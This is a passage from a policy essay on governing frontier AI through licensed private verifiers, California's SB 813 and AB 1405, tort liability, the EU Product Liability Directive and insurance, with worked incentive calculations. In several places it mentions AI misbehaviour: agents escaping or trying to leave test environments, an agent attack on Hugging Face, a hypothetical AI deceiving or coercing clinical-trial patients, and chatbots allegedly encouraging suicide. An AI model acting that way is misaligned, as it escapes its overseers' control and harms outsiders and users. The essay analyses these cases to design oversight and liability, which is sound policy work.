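Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows much of this design but makes participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. Developers that joined would face annual audits. In return, nobody could sue them in tort (for negligence or other civil wrongs) over harm caused by users who misused their models.

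If a criminal used a certified model to write software that empties people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find, but not the developer. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not pay for frauds that people commit by phone. He also argues that a model with human-level intelligence could play a part in almost any wrongdoing, so a court might decide that the developer should have foreseen nearly every misuse. One weakness of the telephone comparison is that a model, unlike a phone line, may give criminals skills they lack.

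A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would not cover claims under other laws, such as consumer protection law. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from an internal test and harms outsiders. OpenAI would therefore have had no protection for the attack on Hugging Face.

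Lawmakers could also offer weaker protection, such as limiting it to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball expects that some developers would not join for the weaker version.

A voluntary scheme that removes certified developers' liability for misuse can work only where developers see lawsuits as a serious threat. If certification costs $20 million a year and a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $50 million, it will join. If it expects to lose only $5 million because courts rarely make developers pay for what users do, it will stay out.

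### What California enacted

When Ball published his proposal, he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Fathom was also the source of a California bill, SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

Early versions of SB 813 resembled Ball's design. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. Each body would have needed a plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own. It would have withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met its requirements.

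The original bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Within weeks, the immunity had become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 includes neither protection.

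The table compares what each scheme would do for a developer.

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Legal effect of the audit or certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer meets its duty to have a licensed regulator |
| Ball | No | Victims cannot sue in tort over misuse by users, with the exceptions above |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | The developer has a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
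| SB 813, May 2025 | No | The court presumes reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise |
| SB 813, as enacted | No | The court can take the audit into account, but it does not decide the case |

The text of the law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), says an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. The law firm summary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. An audit could also count against a developer who ignored a dangerous flaw the auditor found, since the victim's lawyers would want the jury to see the report.

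SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs, but it gives developers little reason to hire one. It expressly does not require an audit. Its clause on lawsuits covers any audit that follows a standard identified under the law, without specifying that an IVO must perform it. Developers might therefore get the same benefit in court from a cheaper auditor. They might still prefer an IVO if customers or insurers trusted the designation.

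The audits also became less ambitious as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version covered audits of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. Another version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had one standard for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The final law has neither standard and instead covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. This is closer to certifying how a company manages risk than to Hadfield and Clark's idea of regulating results.

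A companion law, AB 1405, covers the wider group of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Buyers can learn more from registration about who an auditor is than about how good it is. Applicants list their qualifications, describe their services and provide a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules.

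Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 nine days after signing the two laws. The order moved the agency's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. The agency must also open the register of auditors in 2027, although Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline.

The order also called for recommendations from national experts by November 16, 2026 on several stronger measures. Two of these were placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices and having them check developers' safety policies, public reports and risk assessments. The others were a government-verifiable "kill switch" for frontier models and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. The order asked only for advice on these measures and did not itself require developers to admit IVOs.

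Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028 but sets few rules on who may perform them. California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would combine the two approaches for the largest developers by requiring checks from government-licensed verifiers. Each developer's duties under the bill would depend on its size.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

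Verifiers that compete for clients may be tempted to go easy on them, as Scholl argues the credit rating agencies did before 2008. Compulsory verification does not remove this temptation and may strengthen it, because a developer that would rather not be audited will look for the most lenient verifier.

Hadfield and Clark reply that verifiers would compete only on price and efficiency, not quality, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. This works if the government can measure quality well. If it can't, a verifier can cut its price by doing fewer tests, and the government will mistake the missing tests for efficiency.

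Hadfield and Clark attribute the rating agencies' failures to poor oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them. Hadfield and Clark draw a similar lesson from Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The US aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors had repeatedly warned before the crashes that the regulator's oversight was inadequate. These cases suggest that private checks need strong public supervision, but they also show that governments may not provide it, even when many lives are at stake.

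The main threat against a lenient verifier is the loss of its licence. Suppose a careful verifier has four clients and makes a profit of $5 million a year. By skipping tests, it could save another $2 million. Each client of a careful verifier has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, and each client of a careless one has a 3% chance. At least one of the four will then have an incident in about 4% of years if the verifier is careful and 11% if it is careless. The value of the business today is

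annual profit / (r + h)

where r is the interest rate and h is the yearly chance of losing the licence. At an interest rate of 10%, the verifier's choice depends on how often the government revokes a licence after an incident.

| Government's response to a serious incident | Value of a careful verifier | Value of a careless verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Never revokes the licence | $50 million | $70 million |
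| Revokes it half the time | $42 million | $44 million |
| Always revokes it | $36 million | $33 million |

Being careful is worthwhile for a verifier only if the government revokes the licence after at least two thirds of incidents. That would be harsh on careful verifiers, who will sometimes have incidents through bad luck. A government that investigated each incident and never punished a careful verifier could deter carelessness by catching it about 35% of the time. Good investigations let the government revoke licences less often, but they require access to the verifier's records and people who can understand them.

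Ball's proposal would also penalise a verifier's clients. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid verifiers known for leniency. Developers are well placed to notice leniency because they know how closely the verifier examined their own models.

Ball calls revoking a verifier's licence a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, but it may be hard to use even then. If one verifier had certified the country's three largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and they would lobby hard against it. Developers might even feel safer with a popular, lenient verifier, assuming the government would not dare to punish so many companies. Suspending the licence temporarily, or giving careful clients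 time to move to another verifier, would make the threat more believable but less frightening.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with the more obvious ways to influence a verifier. Under SB 813, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a normal market price, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An earlier version would have banned any financial dependence on that company. The weaker rule stops a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a different verifier the next year. Scholl worries about this threat, and the Gujarat reforms reduced it by assigning auditors at random.

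AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for what is being audited. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, and an earlier version of the bill would have made them wait until 12 months after the audit. Even without discussing a job, an auditor who hopes to work for a developer one day may go easy on it.

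Rival verifiers could also help catch cheating. Hadfield and Clark expect them to watch one another and report it, because exposing a lenient competitor could win over its clients. But a rival would need evidence, and much of that would be confidential. Publishing at least the methods and scope of each audit would make it easier to spot a verifier that had left out an important test. SB 813 requires IVOs to send the state an annual summary of their methods, but not their audit results.

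Hadfield and Clark also want developers to be able to switch verifiers easily, so that verifiers have to keep improving. This makes Scholl's problem worse, because developers can more easily punish a strict verifier by leaving. A government could allow a switch only at the end of a fixed term and give the new verifier the old one's findings. A developer could then leave an expensive or incompetent verifier without escaping a bad report.

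### Judging a verifier when disasters are rare

Regulating by outcomes works best when the outcomes are common. For example, a government could sample transactions and find out within days whether a verifier was keeping fraud at its client banks below a set limit.

Serious incidents at frontier developers are much harder to use as evidence that a verifier is careless. In the revocation example, a careless verifier has a 46% chance of at least one incident among its four clients over five years, compared with 18% for a careful one. It would take about 25 years for the careless verifier's chance to reach 95%, and by then its clients would have replaced their models many times.

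The government could instead count near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment but fails. If there are 20 near misses for every serious incident, a careful verifier's clients would have about 4 near misses in five years and a careless verifier's clients about 12. These counts would be much more useful for comparing verifiers, but only if developers report near misses. A careless verifier might not notice them or insist that they be reported, and would then look safer than a careful one. The executive order proposes wider reporting of loss of control, which would help only if somebody checked that the reports were complete.

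A government would learn more from a few weeks of testing verifiers than from years of waiting for accidents. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could stage attacks to test a private regulator's procedures. For frontier AI, it could give each verifier models with hidden flaws and count how many it finds. Suppose a careful verifier finds 90% of the flaws and a careless one finds 50%. If the government plants 20 flaws and requires verifiers to find at least 16, the careful verifier has a 96% chance of passing and the careless one has less than a 1% chance.

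Testing verifiers with planted flaws has two weaknesses. Verifiers may work harder when they suspect the government is watching, so the government would need a developer's cooperation to plant the flaws in what looks like an ordinary audit. The government can also plant only the kinds of flaw it already knows how to create, so a verifier that is good at finding those may still miss a new kind without either of them knowing.

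California's law does not yet commit the state to any of this. It lists matters that the agency must consider when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, including broken standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. The list does not mention harm caused by the systems an IVO has approved, or how well the IVO does in tests. The agency might be able to consider both under another item, conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. Whether it does could depend largely on the criteria it writes.

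### Too few verifiers

Competition also requires enough verifiers, and frontier AI may not support many. Suppose there are six frontier developers, each willing to pay $10 million a year for verification, and a verifier needs $25 million a year for staff and computers. Each verifier then needs three clients, so the market has room for only two verifiers. Losing one client would leave a verifier with only $20 million, so each developer could threaten to put its verifier out of business by leaving. If the government revoked one of the two licences, it would create a monopoly.

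Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition may fail when only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. They suggest limits on market share and expect a global market to support more verifiers. A market share limit stops one verifier from dominating, but it cannot create enough business for a third. In this example, the government could support more verifiers by paying part of each one's fixed costs. For $15 million a year, it could let three verifiers survive on two clients each. A verifier that lost one of its two clients would still struggle to cover its costs, so it might also need a guaranteed income for a year or two.

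New verifiers also cannot easily prove that they can test frontier models until a developer gives them access to one. SB 813 requires applicants to show their qualifications and planned methods, which will be easier for groups that have already worked with developers. A state could give newcomers a fairer chance by letting applicants demonstrate their skill on an older model with planted flaws.

The rules can also favour established accounting firms. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements on independence and reporting because their own regulator already supervises them. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, which is what the California laws mostly cover. They are less likely to know how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements. This saves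 money, but the agency must take care not to accept a management certificate as evidence that a model is safe.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, warned that designating verifiers before the field has matured could favour particular methods. The concern is reasonable, although BSA's members have an interest in avoiding audits. If the government approved verifiers according to today's benchmarks, a newcomer with a better method might have to use the old one to get a licence. Hadfield and Clark's design lets verifiers choose their methods, which avoids this problem in principle, but only if the government can judge the results without prescribing the test.

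The people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the companies that build them, and may own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from industry. A strict limit on staff could leave a small verifier without the expertise it needs. Requiring people to sell their shares seems less harmful, since they keep their knowledge, but it may put off those who would lose a lot of money by selling early.

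## Does liability work when buyers cannot judge risk?

Liability does not require anyone to measure safety before something goes wrong, whereas government licensing of verifiers does. A developer that has to pay for the harm its system causes gains from every worthwhile precaution, even one that no buyer or regulator notices.

Michael Spence argued in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) that customers who underestimate how often a product fails will not pay enough extra for a reliable one, so producers have too little reason to make it. If producers must cover the losses, he argued, their costs rise with every failure, whatever their customers believe.

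In the lemons example, liability for the extra 60 in damage would raise an unsafe supplier's costs from 30 to 90. Safe suppliers, whose costs are 80, could then undercut unsafe ones even though buyers cannot tell their systems apart. This holds whether the damage falls on buyers or on strangers, so one rule can deal with both hidden quality and harm to others.

All this assumes that every victim sues, that courts always identify the right developer, and that the developer can always pay. Software enforced liability perfectly in the laboratory markets where it worked so well.

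### What a court has to know

Under strict liability, a court has to establish that the developer's system caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, it also has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. That means working out which precautions were available, what they would have cost and how much risk they would have removed, which is much of what buyers could not work out for themselves. Unlike a buyer, though, a court knows what went wrong and can order the developer to hand over internal documents.

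The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, thinks these advantages are not enough, because "victims can't prove what they can't see." It has drafted a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most detailed defence of negligence. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and can judge AI developers the same way without working out what went wrong inside a model. If a model behaves outrageously, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. Victims would then depend less on expert witnesses, many of whom used to work for developers or need developers' permission to test models.

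Product liability law falls between negligence and strict liability. A careful producer can still owe damages for a defective product. The law is close to strict liability if courts count every harmful failure as a defect, but close to negligence if the victim has to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns against treating a product as defective whenever it departs from what its developer intended. Under that rule, a filter that stops 99% of harmful content would be defective each time it missed some of the other 1%, so its developer could owe damages for every failure of a good safety measure, which Geistfeld calls "a perfection tax". He would instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That test is hard to apply to frontier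 AI, because most consumers have little idea what to expect and the developer may not know enough to warn them properly.

The choice of rule also affects whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a model would still cause $50 million in expected harm after every reasonable precaution, and releasing it would earn the developer $40 million. Under strict liability, the developer would not release it. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it would release the model.

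Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this a serious weakness of negligence law. He argues that if nobody knows how to prevent some dangerous behaviour, a court cannot point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be negligent, as when a drug company sells a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Juries would probably reject that defence, but a judge may be reluctant to rule that a company should not have released a product used by millions of people.

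Strict liability can also be too harsh on useful products. Suppose a model's ability to find flaws in software is worth $100 million to the people who fix them, but criminals use it to do $40 million in damage. If the developer earns only $10 million from this ability, strict liability for the damage would lead it to remove the ability, and society would lose a net $60 million. A court applying negligence could weigh the benefits to everyone. Weil would solve the problem with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from removing an ability that exposes it to lawsuits. A subsidy for each useful ability could work in principle, but somebody would have to calculate each one.

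### Why a developer might skip a worthwhile precaution

If a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, a $30 million precaution that halves that chance would prevent $50 million in expected harm. Society would be $20 million better off.

If the developer has only $2 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that in court. Under strict liability, halving the risk saves it an expected 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it. Economists call such a developer judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it could do.

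A developer that can pay the full $10 billion may skip the precaution too. If courts would hold it liable only half the time, because victims cannot identify it or prove their case, the precaution saves it $25 million. More generally, the developer's saving is

reduction in risk × chance of being held liable × the smaller of the harm and its assets

A developer that is certain to be held liable needs at least $6 billion in assets before the precaution is worth its cost. One that can pay full damages takes the precaution only if it expects courts to hold it liable at least 60% of the time. If a developer has limited assets and might also escape liability, its expected payment is its assets multiplied by the chance of being held liable, so a developer with $8 billion takes the precaution only if that chance is at least 75%.

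Courts could make up for missed cases by awarding higher damages in the cases they catch. Doubling the damages would restore the right incentive for the developer that pays half the time, if it had the $20 billion to pay them. Higher damages don't change the incentive for a developer that already stands to lose everything it has.

Negligence gives a judgment-proof developer a stronger incentive to take the precaution, if courts apply the rule accurately. A careful developer owes nothing, so taking the precaution eliminates its expected liability instead of halving it. The table shows the saving under each rule, assuming courts always detect carelessness and hold careless developers liable for all the harm.

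| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $6 billion | $30 million | $60 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

The developer with $4 billion takes the $30 million precaution only under negligence. The one with $2 billion skips it under both rules.

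Ramakrishnan uses a similar argument to defend negligence. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. He argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two safer options.

That is true of the middle option but not of the best one. With the cheapest option, the developer expects to pay $60 million: $10 million for safety, plus $50 million for a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. If courts consider the middle option careful enough, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, so it does. If they insist on the best option, avoiding liability would take $200 million, so the developer chooses the cheapest option and risks bankruptcy. Courts would have good reason to insist on the best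 option, because it would prevent $1.8 billion more in expected harm than the cheapest. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that liability cannot give developers enough reason to prevent harms this large, and that such harms require regulation before they occur.

Liability could even make a developer more reckless. A company that has caused a disaster and expects lawsuits to bankrupt it a few years later might rush out a risky new model, since success could save the company and failure would add little to its losses.

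Another proposal, from a legal scholar writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what the responsible company can pay. It is modeled on the American system in which insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. With five developers worth $2 billion each, the victims in the example could collect the full $10 billion.

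The developer would still save only $10 million by taking the precaution. Its four rivals would together save $40 million, so they would have good reason to pressure it or even pay for the precaution themselves. But they would first have to find out what the developer was doing, and developers do not normally let competitors inspect their unreleased models.

### Tracing the harm

In a negligence case, the victim has to prove both that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Courts usually require each to be more likely than not. A precaution that halves the risk of a disaster would have prevented only half of the disasters that happen without it, so a victim can show only a 50% chance that skipping it caused the harm, which is just short of the standard. If courts applied the standard strictly, the developer would never pay damages for skipping the precaution.

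Weil raises this problem for AI testing, because a victim may be able to show that a developer tested too little but not that more testing would have caught the flaw. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard when it would leave a whole category of deserving victims without compensation. If a company fails to warn customers of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the customers would have heeded a warning. California's highest court let women whose mothers took the hormone DES during pregnancy recover damages from manufacturers according to market share, because the women could not tell which company had made the drug. Courts also tend to demand less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

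Relaxing the standard helps victims who lack proof about a precaution, but it helps less when they cannot identify the developer. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep records of what users ask the model to do. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore reward developers for choosing the form of release that is harder to monitor. A rule that divided damages by market share would be a poor substitute, because developers would pay for misuse of their rivals' models and gain little from making their own safer.

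Developers can also protect themselves by not looking for evidence. An internal test that reveals a danger might help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and it might persuade a jury to award extra damages because the company knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan is especially worried about this for frontier AI, since the public relies on developers to discover most of the risks. He suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate their risks or hire independent evaluators. This would make it more expensive not to investigate, but courts would have to judge whether an investigation was thorough.

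### Suppliers, contracts and criminals

A business chatbot often involves several companies, such as the model's developer, a software company that adapts the model and a firm that offers the chatbot to customers. When the chatbot causes harm, each can blame another. *AI poses new challenge for product liability*, published by the insurer Zurich, contrasts this arrangement with the simple supply chains that older product liability laws were written for.

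The firm that operates an AI system can watch how customers use it, which is a reason to make that firm liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, compares developer and operator liability for false answers from AI and finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. The best rule may also change as the technology improves. Making an operator liable would therefore be a mistake if the operator cannot recognise a dangerous answer.

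Contracts can move liability away from the company best able to reduce the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test or safeguard the model. Some AI providers take part of that liability back by indemnifying their customers.

A contract that shifts risk from an AI developer to a buyer might be harmless if both understood the risk, because the buyer would demand a lower price in return. Buyers who cannot judge the risk will accept too small a discount. The shift can also leave victims without full compensation if the buyer has too little money to pay their claims. Suppose a clinic with $5 million in assets agrees to cover all claims over a developer's AI model, and the model does $50 million in harm to patients. If the patients can sue only the clinic, they recover at most a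 tenth of their losses. The contract does not bind the patients, so a law that lets them sue the developer directly would solve much of this problem.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* notes that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid them. It favours making the AI company pay for physical harm if the company can prevent the harm most cheaply, if liability cannot make consumers more careful, and if the remaining risk is insurable, which excludes the largest catastrophes.

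Criminals who misuse a model often cannot be found or cannot pay for the damage, so the developer is often the only party worth suing. The Future of Life Institute compares frontier AI development to blasting or storing explosives, which already carry strict liability. But Ramakrishnan points out that American courts usually impose strict liability on people who use dangerous products, not those who sell them. They have reasoned, for example, that guns are dangerous because of improper use rather than because of their sale. Common activities also do not normally qualify as abnormally dangerous, so the argument for strict liability could weaken as more companies develop powerful models.

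A legislature could override these rules and impose strict liability only for dangerous abilities, but it would still have to define those abilities. Carrying out a cyberattack without human help would clearly qualify, yet a model needs some of the same skills to help a company find weaknesses in its own software.

### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, wants liability to cover even disasters too large for any developer to pay for or any insurer to cover. He proposes strict liability, mandatory insurance for developers, and punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award punitive damages after a smaller accident that revealed a risk of something much worse.

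In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot find enough willing patients, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Punitive damages would also charge the developer for deploying a system that might have pursued a more dangerous goal in the same way.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets releases a model with a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $500 million, but the developer expects to lose only $10 million from it, because it would go bankrupt. Punitive damages of $4.9 billion after the smaller accident would add the missing $490 million to the developer's expected losses, while it could still pay.

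Those punitive damages would be 98 times the victims' actual losses. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. American law also normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. *Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”*, a summary of Weil's paper, therefore calls for courts or legislatures to change the rules.

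The amount of punitive damages also depends on a risk that nobody can measure well. If one jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 0.01%, their awards will differ by a factor of ten. Weil's proposal requires courts to estimate the risks that are hardest to measure, although strict liability was supposed to spare them from estimating risks.

Weil acknowledges that his scheme can deter only disasters that are associated with smaller, more likely accidents. If a model behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, courts have no earlier accident for which to award damages. Developers could also reduce their expected damages by preventing the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, cutting the chance of the small accident from 10% to 1% would reduce the expected punitive damages from $490 million to $49 million. Weil would therefore base the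 damages partly on how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers pay most where preventing the small accident would also help prevent the catastrophe.

Liability has a similar limit in the economic model in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024; later version in The Economic Journal, 2026). The model covers products such as self-driving cars, in which AI takes over some decisions from human users. The AI can cause ordinary accidents, as people do, but it may also cause harm so large that full liability is impractical. Making developers pay more than the actual loss after ordinary accidents can stop them from giving the AI too much autonomy. This can benefit society even if it reduces research spending.

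The extra liability works well when research reduces all the AI's risks together, because the developer then has fewer ordinary accidents to pay for. It works less well when research can target extreme risks. A developer that spends $30 million solely on preventing a catastrophe will still have as many ordinary accidents, so the extra liability gives it no reason to spend the money. Chen and Hua find that no liability rule achieves the best outcome in this case and that regulation limiting extreme risk can work better.

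### When lawsuits cost more than they prevent

Liability may also be wasteful where other pressures already keep products safe. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that its benefits often do not justify its cost for widely sold products. Customers avoid products with a bad record, regulators set minimum standards, and victims often have insurance that pays their medical bills. Paying a victim a dollar through the courts costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. At that rate, if lawsuits paid victims of AI $100 million a year, they would have to prevent over $100 million in harm a year to justify their cost on safety grounds alone.

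This objection is most convincing for everyday accuracy, since a dissatisfied customer can change suppliers without going to court. Liability can add the most for rare failures and harm to strangers, where market pressure is weakest, although some of these harms are also the hardest to trace or pay for.

### The new European directive

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace its 1985 law. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules cover earlier products. Under the new rules, software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any business activity.

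The developer can be liable without being careless, but the victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

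Companies cannot use contracts to avoid this liability to victims. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, which matters when a business builds an application on someone else's model. A developer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. It may escape liability if existing scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence could be important for AI because researchers still cannot predict many failures.

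The directive protects strangers as well as customers, but only individuals can claim. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover financial loss alone, discrimination or damage to property used only for business. Hugging Face, for example, could not have claimed under these rules after the attack by OpenAI's agents, because it is a company. The rules also may not cover a model that a developer is still testing internally, because it is probably not on the market.

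The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by helping people bring claims under national negligence laws. Courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on national laws, which differ between countries.

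### Chatbot cases in American courts

In the United States, AI developers are clearly subject to ordinary negligence law, but it is less certain that a model counts as a product. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. He would extend the developer's duty to cover the AI's behaviour when it would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

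Two rulings in May 2025 went in opposite directions. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done differently. Critics of negligence worry about this problem of proof.

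In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Claims against Google, which had links to the company, also survived. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones. Settlements may compensate families, but they give other courts no final ruling to follow.

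The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son to kill himself. They claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before Google did. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions, and that Adam already had a mental illness. The case therefore raises both difficult questions in a negligence claim: whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness caused the death. Seven more families sued frontier developers that November over psychosis and suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026).

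Other suits concern harm to people who were not using the chatbot. In December 2025, the estate of a woman whose son killed her sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Zurich reports that OpenAI also faces a civil suit and a criminal investigation over whether its model contributed to a shooting at Florida State University.

State legislatures have started to change liability rules too. California now bars developers from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right to sue AI developers for product liability.

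These suits are easier to bring than many future AI cases would be, because the victims are identifiable and a record of the conversation can show what the chatbot told its user. When a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack thousands of people, the victims may not be identifiable and there may be no record of the conversation.

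## Can insurers assess safety in the buyer's place?

A company that could owe damages usually wants insurance. Because the insurer would pay the claims, it has good reason to find out how dangerous the company's AI system is. It can charge risky customers more, demand precautions and turn away the worst applicants. A buyer who cannot judge safety might then learn something from a developer's premium, or from the fact that nobody will insure it. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance.

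Whether insurers can assess safety in the buyer's place depends on liability, because insurers only worry about harm that their customers would have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that insurance probably won't work without liability. For example, if victims cannot trace a cyberattack to a particular model, its developer's insurer won't have to pay a claim.

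### What a premium can do

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

Suppose a company's AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, and the company would be liable for all of it. A precaution that costs $600,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $1 million in expected harm each year. The table shows how much the precaution saves the company, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

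| The company's position | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay every claim | $1 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $20 million in assets | $200,000 | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that ignores the precaution | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that reflects the precaution | $1 million | Yes |

Insurance can therefore correct the incentives of a judgment-proof company, but only if the insurer can tell whether the company took the precaution. The law might also have to require the insurance, because the company with $20 million may not want it. Full cover would cost about $2 million a year, five times what the company expects to lose without it. Insurers can reduce moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, but in this example the company would have to bear at least 60% of the loss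 before the precaution was worth its cost to the company.

A premium is also hard for buyers to interpret. One developer may pay more than another because it is more dangerous, is larger or bought more cover. Buyers can more easily check whether a developer is insured. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that insurers sell policies to major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors. But an insurer that covers only the first $50 million of a loss has no financial reason to care whether the accident costs $50 million or $50 billion.

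### When insurers reduce harm

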